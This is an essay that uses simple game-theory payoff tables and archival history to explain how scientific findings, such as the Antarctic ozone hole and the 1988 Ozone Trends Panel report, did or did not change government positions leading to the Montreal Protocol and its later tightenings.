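# How scientific discoveries changed what governments wanted in nuclear, ozone and climate politics, and what AI evidence could do the same

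## How evidence can change what a government wants

No world government can order a state to scrap its missiles or close a chemical plant, so countries limit dangerous activities by agreement, and a limit holds only where governments prefer it to the alternatives. Their preferences depend partly on what they believe an activity does, and scientists have changed those beliefs several times in the past half century. In 1983 researchers warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet after a nuclear war. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has reported on global warming with increasing confidence, while the world's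 emissions have mostly kept rising. Governments now have to judge evidence about artificial intelligence.

Alarming evidence came before a strict treaty in one case and before much weaker action in another, partly because there are several kinds of alarming evidence. Basic game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is enough to tell them apart.

### Two countries, four versions

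Suppose two identical countries, A and B, each gain 4 by continuing an activity that harms both, and nothing by stopping. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a government, based on the gains and losses it perceives. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether each country continues or stops, and a government's ranking of outcomes is the order in which it prefers them. The table gives A's payoffs. B's are the same with the countries' roles swapped.

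| Version | Both restrain | Only B restrains | Only A restrains | Nobody restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Each country's activity costs itself 3 and the other 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (b) Both harms rise to 5 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| (c) Only the harm to the other country rises, to 7 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −6 |
| (d) As (a), plus a catastrophe costing each country 10 if either continues | 0 | −9 | −13 | −12 |

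In (a), if B stops, A gets 0 by stopping too and 4 − 3 = 1 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −3 by stopping and 4 − 3 − 3 = −2 by continuing. Either way, A does better by 1 if it continues. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and each gets −2, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could get both to stop, but each would then gain 1 by cheating, so the treaty needs a penalty for cheating or a payment for complying.

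Suppose scientists then find that the activity is worse than anyone thought, and both harms rise to 5. A's own activity now brings it a benefit of 4 and a harm of 5, so A stops even without a treaty. B does the same. Something like this may have happened with ozone. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites calculations by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the benefits of the Montreal Protocol justified even unilateral action by influential states.

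Version (c) looks as frightening as (b) because the totals are the same. Each country's activity does 10 of damage in total, up from 6 in (a), and each country ends at −6 if neither stops. But all the extra damage falls on the neighbour. Each country still gains 1 by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. A scientific panel that published only the total damage would publish the same number for (b) and (c), even though the activity ends in (b) and continues in (c).

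The evidence in (c) does give both countries more reason to negotiate, because a treaty now saves each of them 6 instead of 2. It also strengthens the threat to resume the activity if the other side cheats, though how much is doubtful. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that credible ways of enforcing such treaties are generally weak, even among countries that deal with each other repeatedly, because after a breach the parties would usually rather renegotiate than carry out a punishment that hurts them too.

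In version (d) the new evidence reveals a threshold, a level of an activity beyond which harm rises abruptly. If B stops, A gets 0 by stopping and −9 by continuing, so it stops. If B continues, the catastrophe happens anyway, and A may as well take its gain: −12 is better than −13. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to restrain itself provided that the other does too. It has two stable results, one good and one bad, and CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a textbook unit, points out that countries can get stuck in the bad one if each expects the other to carry on as before. With these numbers, though, the trust required is small. A does better by stopping as long as it puts the chance that B will stop above one in ten. (For a catastrophe costing 2, it would need better than even odds.)

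### What a threshold does, and what uncertainty does to it

Barrett modeled this for many countries. Each country benefits in proportion to the world's total emissions cuts, and its costs rise with the square of its own cuts. If the total falls short of a threshold, every country also suffers a large fixed loss. When everyone knows where the threshold lies, and the loss is very large compared with the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to coordinate countries that already want to comply. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." When the loss is more modest, the treaty needs enforcement and achieves little.

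The result in (d) depends heavily on governments knowing where the threshold lies. Suppose scientists can say only that each country that continues adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A's own activity then reduces its expected payoff by 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gains by continuing. The prisoner's dilemma returns, with a worse outcome than before. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe is much less damaging. If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the average is still 10, and a government that goes by averages behaves as in (d). Barrett found the same contrast in his larger model, and the laboratory experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) are consistent with it.

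In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) examined all 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the outcomes without ties. They judged 25 of them potentially relevant to climate talks, and argued that evidence of severe risk makes a coordination game a better description than a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument depends on the severe risk having a threshold that governments can locate. Severity of the kind in version (c) leaves the ranking of outcomes the same as in (a), and as CORE Econ stresses, the order of the payoffs determines which game is being played.

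Evidence that reveals nothing about danger can also lead a government to stop the activity. If engineers find a substitute and the gain from continuing falls from 4 to 2, then in version (a) A gets 2 − 3 = −1 from its own activity and stops. CORE Econ gives renewable energy as a real example, since it is now the cheapest option in some regions. A discovery can therefore change the size of the harm, who bears it, whether there is a threshold, or how much a government loses by stopping, and a government may react to one of these changes and ignore another.

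### Where governments' positions come from

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta based an account of environmental diplomacy on the differences between countries. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) sorts countries by ecological vulnerability (how much damage the pollution does to them) and abatement cost (what it would cost them to cut it). Vulnerable countries with low costs are "pushers", who demand strict rules. Countries with low vulnerability and high costs are "draggers". Countries are "intermediates" if both are high and "bystanders" if both are low.

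This account explains what governments ask for in negotiations, which can differ from what they do at home. Vulnerability includes damage from pollution that blows in from abroad, so a government that learns it is in version (c) may push hard for a treaty while its own factories keep polluting.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that the scheme predicted governments' positions on ozone well. For acid rain in Europe, it explained only the pushers, while most other countries stayed passive whatever their category. They also discuss a study by Ian Rowlands, who applied the scheme to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Rowlands sorted countries into three kinds of response, so random guessing would have got about eight right. Even in the ozone talks, two important governments fitted badly. The scheme classed West Germany as a dragger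 and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end. These exceptions are a problem for the scheme because a theory about evidence has to explain why governments change their positions.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer a partial explanation. In the restatement, they accept that decision makers respond to their perception of a risk, informed by science, and that this perception can change while the environment stays the same. Their example is West Germany, which changed its acid rain policy in the early 1980s when new evidence about who bore the harm showed Germans how badly their own forests had suffered.

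The rival account focuses on the people who bring governments such news. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that governments often do not know what their interests are on technical questions. They turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. By telling a government who would win and lose from a course of action, the network can lead it to redefine its interests or discover new ones. The network usually gets this chance after a shock or a failed policy, when officials are unsure even of what would serve them politically. Members who take posts in ministries and international secretariats can make the network's influence last.

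Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), argued that a network of this kind affected the timing and strictness of the rules on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived industrial chemicals whose chlorine destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), made a similar argument about American nuclear arms control specialists, though he described them as several factions with some common ground and common rivals.

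If experts persuade a government that it is vulnerable, they have changed one of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two quantities, so both theories predict that its position will move. The theories disagree about whether the network has any further effect once the exposure and the costs are known. Comparing countries with similar exposure and costs, but where experts had different access to power, would test this. Haas called for comparisons between countries where a network was active and countries where it was not, but few researchers seem to have made them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research focused narrowly on groups of scientists, in single cases.

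Haas also acknowledged that states have reacted differently to the same expert consensus, and that better knowledge does not always favour cooperation. In talks on international commodity agreements, a consensus emerged that the parties had no joint gains to make, and the effort collapsed.

### Treaties built to take in new evidence

Governments often write environmental treaties in stages, partly because they expect to learn more. The first stage is usually a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures but few firm obligations. A protocol is a later treaty under the convention that sets binding limits. The convention's parties must sign and ratify it separately, according to InforMEA, the United Nations' information service on environmental treaties. An amendment changes the text of an existing treaty, using a procedure set out in that treaty. Koivurova and Pölönen describe protocols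 and amendments as ways for a treaty system to adapt as circumstances change.

Negotiating a treaty in stages lets governments respond to new evidence, but does not oblige them to base their targets on it. Europe's acid rain treaties are an example. According to a note by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), governments agreed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979 and later added protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. The first sulphur protocol required a cut of at least 30 percent. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta write in their 1994 article that governments chose that figure for purely political reasons.

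### Three tests of whether evidence mattered

When a treaty follows a discovery, the discovery may not have caused it. Haas's method was to trace what the experts did and whom they persuaded, then ask which other outcomes had been possible and what else could explain the decision. Three simpler questions cover most of this, and they apply equally to ozone, nuclear weapons, climate and AI.

A finding can cause a government to change its position only if it comes before the change, though a later finding may harden the new position. The relevant date is when the government changed its mind, which may be months or years before it signs anything. Coming first is only weak evidence that a finding caused the change, since many other things also came first.

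One sign that a finding changed what a government wanted is that internal documents cite it. Cabinet papers and instructions to negotiators are better evidence than speeches because, as Haas noted, leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to share the blame. They may also quote the uncertainties as a reason to wait. It matters whose documents they are. Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the sulphur protocol, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it, so a historian with only the department's files would misjudge what the government wanted.

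Other changes that coincide with new evidence can also change what a government wants. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that falling abatement costs made countries more willing to accept strict ozone rules, and that countries with clean technology to sell favoured stricter rules on both ozone and acid rain. Personal conviction and pressure from allies also matter. They cite Yasuko Kawashima, who conducted interviews on the climate policies of five rich countries and found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost, while pressure within the European Union had shifted Britain's position.

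This third question is often the hardest to settle. In the worked example, the activity ends if both harms rise from 3 to 5, or if the gain falls from 4 to 2. If a frightening measurement and a cheap substitute arrive in the same year, we can't tell from the two countries' behavior which one was responsible.

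## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1987

Governments had already been arguing about CFCs for a decade when the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was published in May 1985, and the reasons American officials gave one another in private for the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 had little to do with Antarctica. The popular account is that the discovery produced the protocol. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the sustainable development institute IISD, gives this account.

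### Acting on a prediction

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs might destroy it. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can break up thousands of ozone molecules without being used up. Some CFCs last for over a century, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

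The United States acted on this prediction before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. The National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to delay regulation, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed phasing out CFC spray cans the next month, and the ban on nonessential aerosols followed in 1978. The ban cost little because other propellants were available. Meadows (1987), in a newspaper column, put the resulting fall in world CFC output at 25 percent, though other uses of CFCs then grew.

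Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The EPA did not need proof of harm, which mattered a great deal ten years later.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. This framework convention committed them to do research and share information but did not limit CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to copy their aerosol bans, while Britain, France and West Germany doubted that there was a problem. The environmentalist Konrad von Moltke told Meadows the convention was "an agreement to disagree." A State Department memo attached to Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987) records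 that the delegates still agreed to hold scientific and economic workshops and then resume talks, aiming for a protocol in 1987 if possible. Governments had therefore chosen this target year about two months before the journal *Nature* reported the ozone hole.

### What the British found, and why NASA was late

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured the total ozone above its Halley Bay station for decades. They found that ozone in September and October, the Antarctic early spring, was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. It recovered later in the season. They suspected that chlorine was destroying the ozone in the extreme cold of the polar vortex, the mass of air that circulates over Antarctica in winter.

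Atmospheric scientists had expected CFCs to show their first effect at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, total ozone overhead would then fall by only about 1 percent per decade, a change that would take ten years or more to detect. The scientists' models lacked the reactions that destroy ozone in extreme cold, and no one knew of a chlorine threshold. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without visible effect, and that ozone began to collapse only when chlorine passed two parts per billion.

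An American satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978, but NASA did not raise the alarm. Benedick gave the senators the usual explanation, that the computers automatically rejected readings that looked too low. Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone data team, called this a myth in a letter printed in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He traced the story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

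In McPeters's account, the software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone) as possibly wrong, because nobody had ever reliably measured so little. In July 1984 his team was processing data from the previous October and noticed a sudden jump in flagged readings. They checked these against data from the South Pole, the only ground station whose figures they had; Halley Bay did not send its data to the world archive. The South Pole station had reported a normal 300 units because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The NASA team waited for better South Pole readings, which arrived that autumn and confirmed the loss. In December 1984 they submitted a summary to a conference that met the following August.

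The myth has a little truth in it. Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge that the software could not reliably process values far below 200 units and rejected a lot of Antarctic data until the team adjusted it. NASA also missed an earlier chance in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to one of its centres to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings. His letter went to staff who worked on balloons and rockets. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, and the reconstruction by RealClimate (2017), a climate science blog, relies partly on their statements. Still, the conference summary predates the British paper by five months, which is hard to explain if the computer had simply thrown the readings away.

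### What officials knew in 1987

The British finding did not settle what had caused the hole. The cabinet papers in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) include a summary of the science for the officials deciding American policy. The summary gives the seasonal ozone loss as 40 to 50 percent and states that "the cause is not established". It describes the observations as consistent with the chlorine hypothesis but not proof of it.

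The evidence from the rest of the world was no clearer. Dozens of ground stations had found no trend in ozone since 1960. Satellites and a smaller set of stations had recorded a decline, mostly since 1981, but that could have come from a drifting sensor, a volcanic eruption, El Niño or changes in the sun. Scientists could read the data as showing either no obvious loss caused by humans or a decline two to three times faster than theory predicted. They were due to finish re-examining the records in late autumn, after the planned signing.

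Benedick's testimony supports this. He said that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes, and that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global depletion for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Proof that CFCs were to blame came from an Antarctic expedition still under way during the Montreal conference, and from the Ozone Trends Panel in March 1988.

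### How the United States decided

In November 1986 the State Department authorized its negotiators to seek a freeze on CFCs followed by cuts of as much as 95 percent. Early in 1987 other parts of the Reagan administration tried to reverse this position. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtained and published many of the relevant papers, identifies Interior Secretary Donald Hodel as the leader of the resistance, with support from the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office. They questioned the science and the cost to industry, and some suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

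But if the talks failed, the United States would probably have to restrict CFCs alone instead of carrying on as before. Environmentalists had sued the EPA, and a court order required it to propose a decision on new CFC rules by December 1987, under a law that did not demand proof. Bills in Congress would have cut American CFCs by up to 95 percent regardless of what other countries did. In June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with an automatic cut of at least half. Secretary of State George Shultz made this argument to Attorney General Edwin Meese on 1 June, writing that controls on the United States alone would be the worst possible outcome for its industry and consumers.

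In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group representing about 500 producers and users, dropped its blanket opposition to controls and accepted the idea of a global limit on the growth of production capacity.

The Council of Economic Advisers then weighed the costs against the benefits. In the memo *Ozone Background Paper*, council member Moore (1987) started from the EPA's estimate that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued preventing these deaths at $1,328 billion, or roughly $1.3 million each, after discounting for the years before they would occur. The cost would be at most $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times as large. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this step was also justified,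 but by a much smaller margin.

These projections came from models that assumed people would not change their behaviour in the sun. The costs were also uncertain. Chemical companies needed another five to ten years to bring substitutes to market, and DuPont expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. But CFCs were a small part of the price of most products that used them, and the EPA thought that cuts equal to 30 percent of use would cost less than 15 cents a kilogram. With a ratio of benefits to costs of 100 to 1, the first step would be worth taking even if the estimates were badly wrong.

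Numbers like these can change a government's ranking of outcomes. Moore compared a worldwide agreement with no agreement, but his figures also allow a rough estimate of what a country would gain by acting alone. The United States used 27 percent of the world's CFCs. If cutting alone had brought it only a tenth of the benefit, that would still have been about $133 billion, ten times the highest cost estimate. It would have broken even with 1 percent of the benefit. On this rough arithmetic, the United States gained by cutting its CFC use whatever others did, as in version (b) of the worked example, so the United States, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

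The Council of Economic Advisers, however, preferred a treaty to acting alone. *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), its talking points for a meeting with Reagan, argued that the United States could not protect the ozone layer by itself and that other producers would benefit from American cuts without making their own. Growth abroad could indeed have cancelled out much of an American cut. The council used the health benefits to argue for a strong treaty. It also admitted that it had been sceptical at first, so the analysis seems to have changed at least one agency's mind.

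Reagan met his cabinet on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." On 24 June he saw a memo from the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee in charge, and initialled his choices. Everyone on the council supported a freeze, but they disagreed about the further 30 percent cut. State and the EPA wanted it to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Six agencies wanted it only if a majority voted in favour, and Interior, Commerce and the science office did not want to schedule it at all. Reagan sided with State and the EPA against the nine other agencies.

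Nobody has found a document that explains the change between 18 and 24 June. The National Security Archive calls it "something of a mystery" and infers that the economic analysis must have played a major role. Benedick credited Shultz. Reagan had also had two skin cancers removed, in 1985 and 1987. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that businesses backed the idea.

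The economists should not get too much credit. Their memo came six months after the State Department had adopted its position, so it may have helped rescue the policy but could not have inspired it. The memo also gave its strongest support to measures that most of the cabinet already accepted, the freeze and the first cut, which would prevent about 93 percent of the deaths it counted.

### The other governments and the final text

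The European Community was the main opponent of strict controls. Benedick accused it of speaking for a few large chemical companies, and recalled finding an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The Community had limited its production by voluntary agreement since 1979. By June 1987 it had proposed a freeze and an automatic 20 percent cut, and had agreed to consider the further 30 percent. Two of its members, Belgium and Denmark, quietly supported the Americans.

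Japan and the Soviet Union at first wanted the protocol to cover only two CFCs, as the EC did. In December 1986 both also asked to delay the next round of talks, according to the US Embassy in France's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986). As late as July 1987, American diplomats reported that the EC's stance was encouraging both to resist large cuts. The Soviet government was particularly worried about halons, bromine compounds that also destroy ozone, because it used them to put out fires in military aircraft.

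India, like China, did not attend the December session. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution". American officials partly agreed, predicting in the May cabinet papers that developing countries would give little weight to the most common skin cancers, because darker skin protects against them.

The EC and the United States also disagreed about what to limit. The EC wanted to cap only production, while the United States wanted to cap consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. Robert Reinstein, an American trade negotiator, explained in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Europe exported about 40 percent of its output. Under a production cap, it could have kept supplying its own customers by exporting less, leaving importers with the shortage.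 Over dinner, he and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise that would limit both production and consumption. Neither had permission to propose it, so a Swedish delegate proposed it instead.

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, covered five CFCs and three halons. Members had to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels by about 1990, then cut them by 20 percent by 1994 and by a further 30 percent by 1999, according to a January 1988 summary on EJnet. They only had to freeze halons. Developing countries with low use had ten years before the limits applied to them. Governments would regularly review the controls against new scientific evidence.

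Members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and restrict trade in those too. Reinstein had South Korea in mind, where manufacturers could have gone on using cheap CFCs and undercut refrigerator makers in other countries. Staying out would have put their main export markets at risk, so the treaty itself gave even governments that did not care about ozone a reason to join. Reinstein said that members never had to impose the restrictions.

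### Did the hole cause the treaty?

At Vienna in March 1985, the United States was still promoting aerosol bans. American industry changed its position in September 1986, and that November the State Department asked for cuts of up to 95 percent. The ozone hole became public before either change, so it is an obvious candidate for the cause.

Internal documents give it much less support. The May 1987 background paper describes the hole as an unsolved puzzle, but Shultz's letter to Meese, the economists' memo and talking points, and the memo that Reagan initialled don't mention it. Their arguments rested on models developed from the 1974 hypothesis, on the estimated deaths and costs, and on the threat of unilateral controls.

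This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials who were privately alarmed by the hole had good reason not to mention it. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, since opponents could use any exaggeration against them, and an argument based on an unexplained hole would have been easy to attack.

People involved at the time did think the discovery mattered. Reinstein called it "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Meadows wrote, a month before the Protocol was signed, that the discovery had started a burst of research, activism and international meetings. Rowland gave a satellite image of the hole to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985, and similar pictures soon appeared around the world. It was also reasonable to worry before the cause was known. Scientists had expected ozone to fall by 1 percent a decade and had missed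 a 40 percent loss over Antarctica, so their forecasts for everywhere else might also be too optimistic. But nobody could yet say how much chlorine would set off a collapse, so the hole did not give governments a known threshold that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Bhartia and McPeters, who had good reason to emphasize the discovery's importance, wrote that it arguably did not directly influence the signing. They thought it had more effect afterwards, when it helped the public and politicians accept the phase-out. Britain's response also fits the popular account poorly. British scientists found the hole, but their government kept opposing strict controls, and Benedick claimed that the government stopped funding the Antarctic team for political reasons.

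The ozone hole most likely influenced the treaty through American politics. Public alarm may have strengthened Congress's demands, which made unilateral controls more likely and a treaty more attractive to an administration that disliked regulation. The court case and the 1977 law would have created some of that pressure even without the hole. In other countries, diplomacy seems to have mattered as much as evidence. West German and Japanese officials told the Americans that high-level lobbying from Washington had led them to rethink their positions.

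The hole could also have made the treaty stricter without being the reason for having one. Von Moltke spent those two years campaigning on both sides of the Atlantic. But he told Meadows in August 1987 that a year earlier, when the hole had been public knowledge for fifteen months, he had still thought a 30 percent cut was the best anyone could hope for.

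## Proof that CFCs were to blame and the tightening of the ozone treaty, 1988 to 1992

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. By November 1992 they had agreed to give up CFCs almost completely by 1996. Between the two agreements, scientists showed that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and Benedick later wrote that governments moved rapidly once they had this "smoking gun". The proof seems to explain why governments decided to end CFC use instead of halving it, but it explains less about how quickly they did so.

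### How aircraft identified the cause

In 1987 scientists still had several explanations for the ozone hole, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone. The winds might have changed, so that air over Antarctica rose in spring instead of sinking and brought up ozone-poor air from below. Or nitrogen oxides, which solar activity creates high in the atmosphere, might be drifting down and destroying ozone.

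The chlorine reactions that chemists had known since 1974 did not explain why ozone was disappearing in the lower stratosphere, because they need single oxygen atoms, which are common only higher up. In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA and colleagues proposed that reactions on clouds caused the loss. The stratosphere is usually too warm for clouds, but they form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Most of the chlorine there is in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surface of cloud particles, these compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Each atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules can then combine, and sunlight breaks the pair apart, freeing the chlorine to destroy more ozone without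 any need for single oxygen atoms.

If this was right, an aircraft flying into the hole should find a lot of chlorine monoxide. In August and September 1987, NASA flew the ER-2 (a converted U-2 spy plane) and a lower-flying DC-8 from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. NOAA's *Research Overview* shows the results of two ER-2 flights. On 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65°S, but ozone stayed level. By 16 September, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, ozone had fallen steeply in the air that was rich in chlorine monoxide.

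The September flight alone would have been weaker evidence. Air inside the polar vortex differs from air outside it in many ways, so high chlorine monoxide and low ozone could have been two unrelated features of the same air. The August flight showed that chlorine monoxide was already high while ozone was still normal. The measurements also contradicted the other explanations. The ER-2 found very little nitrogen oxide in the hole, which ruled out the solar theory, and the low levels of nitrous oxide (a gas that comes from the ground) meant that air was not rising from below. Anderson, Toohey and Brune (1991), in *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, reported that chlorine monoxide in the vortex was about a hundred times its normal level. They also compared the rate of ozone loss with the rate chemists would predict.

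NOAA's *Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* lists the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, an American industry group, among the expedition's funders. Benedick told the Senate that the companies hoped controls would prove unnecessary but wanted an answer either way. The scientists announced preliminary results about two weeks after the treaty was signed.

### What the Ozone Trends Panel added

The Antarctic findings did not show whether ozone was also falling above the countries that made most of the CFCs. In October 1986 NASA and its partners had set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with more than 100 scientists, to recheck nearly all the ozone measurements from the ground and from satellites. The panel reported on 15 March 1988 that, after allowing for the solar cycle and other natural variation, average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986.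 This band includes most of the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent, while most models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 percent.

Benedick told the Senate that the report implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". The panel came close to saying this about Antarctica, where it concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that manmade chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone loss. It was much more careful about the north, where it wrote that the losses "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, chiefly CFCs. The panel also rejected the most alarming estimate in circulation, that the world was losing about 1 percent of its ozone a year. The researchers who had argued this from satellite data had made wrong assumptions about how one part of the instrument was wearing out.

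So governments had firm proof of what was destroying ozone over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives. Over their own citizens, scientists had measured a loss but had identified only a probable cause. The northern losses were small, but they showed that the models behind the Protocol had predicted too little damage. Antarctica also gave scientists a target for chlorine, which was then at three parts per billion and rising. Benedick said that merely stabilizing it would make the hole permanent, and that closing the hole meant getting back to about two. Halving CFC use could not achieve this, because CFCs last so long that even half the 1986 emissions would have added them faster than the atmosphere could remove them.

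### From halving to ending CFCs

The US Senate approved the Protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, a day before the panel reported, so the report cannot have influenced the vote. The report had a clearer effect on DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

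Costs and technology can hardly have changed much in those three weeks, so the report very probably caused the reversal. DuPont had reasons to trust it, since one of its own scientists, Mack McFarland, was on the panel, and the company had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. But the treaty had already made the decision less costly, because DuPont was going to lose much of its CFC market anyway and could hope to sell the replacements.

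Britain changed its position more slowly. It had resisted strict controls throughout the Montreal talks, but in the autumn of 1988 it began to call for cuts of at least 85 percent. Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, spoke about the ozone hole to the Royal Society that September. In March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers agreed to end CFCs by 2000, and days later Thatcher hosted an international conference in London on saving the ozone layer. The evidence came before this change, but so did a shift in British industry's interests, since ICI, the main British producer, was by then developing its own substitutes. The timing fits both explanations, so we can learn less from it than from DuPont's timing.

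Governments tightened the treaty in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table shows the limits for rich countries, which had exemptions for some essential uses.

| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs | Freeze, then cut 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999 | Cut 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, end by 2000 | Cut 75% by 1994, end by 1996 |
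| Halons | Freeze | Cut 50% by 1995, end by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | No binding limit | Freeze in 1996, end by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | No limit | No limit | Freeze in 1995 |

The London meeting also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of giving up these chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had known about the proof since 1988, so the money and the treaty's trade restrictions better explain their decisions. Poorer countries had ten years beyond the London deadlines, so they had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

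Ozone loss looked worse by the time of the Copenhagen meeting. According to NOAA, the 1991 assessment found that northern ozone had fallen faster in the 1980s than over the whole period since 1970, by about 2 percentage points per decade. This was true in winter and also in summer, when people spend most time in the sun. In early February 1992 NASA reported record levels of chlorine monoxide over Canada and New England, and warned that a hole might open over the Arctic. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and within days President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The chlorine monoxide was real, but no Arctic hole appeared that spring, so a forecast that didn't come true may have hurried the politicians.

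### The treaty's route from evidence to limits

The Protocol required its members to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. According to the Montreal Protocol Assessment Panels' *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, the science panel's co-chairs plan the report and choose authors, several outside reviewers comment on each chapter by mail, and the panel then meets for a week to agree on the conclusions and finish the summary.

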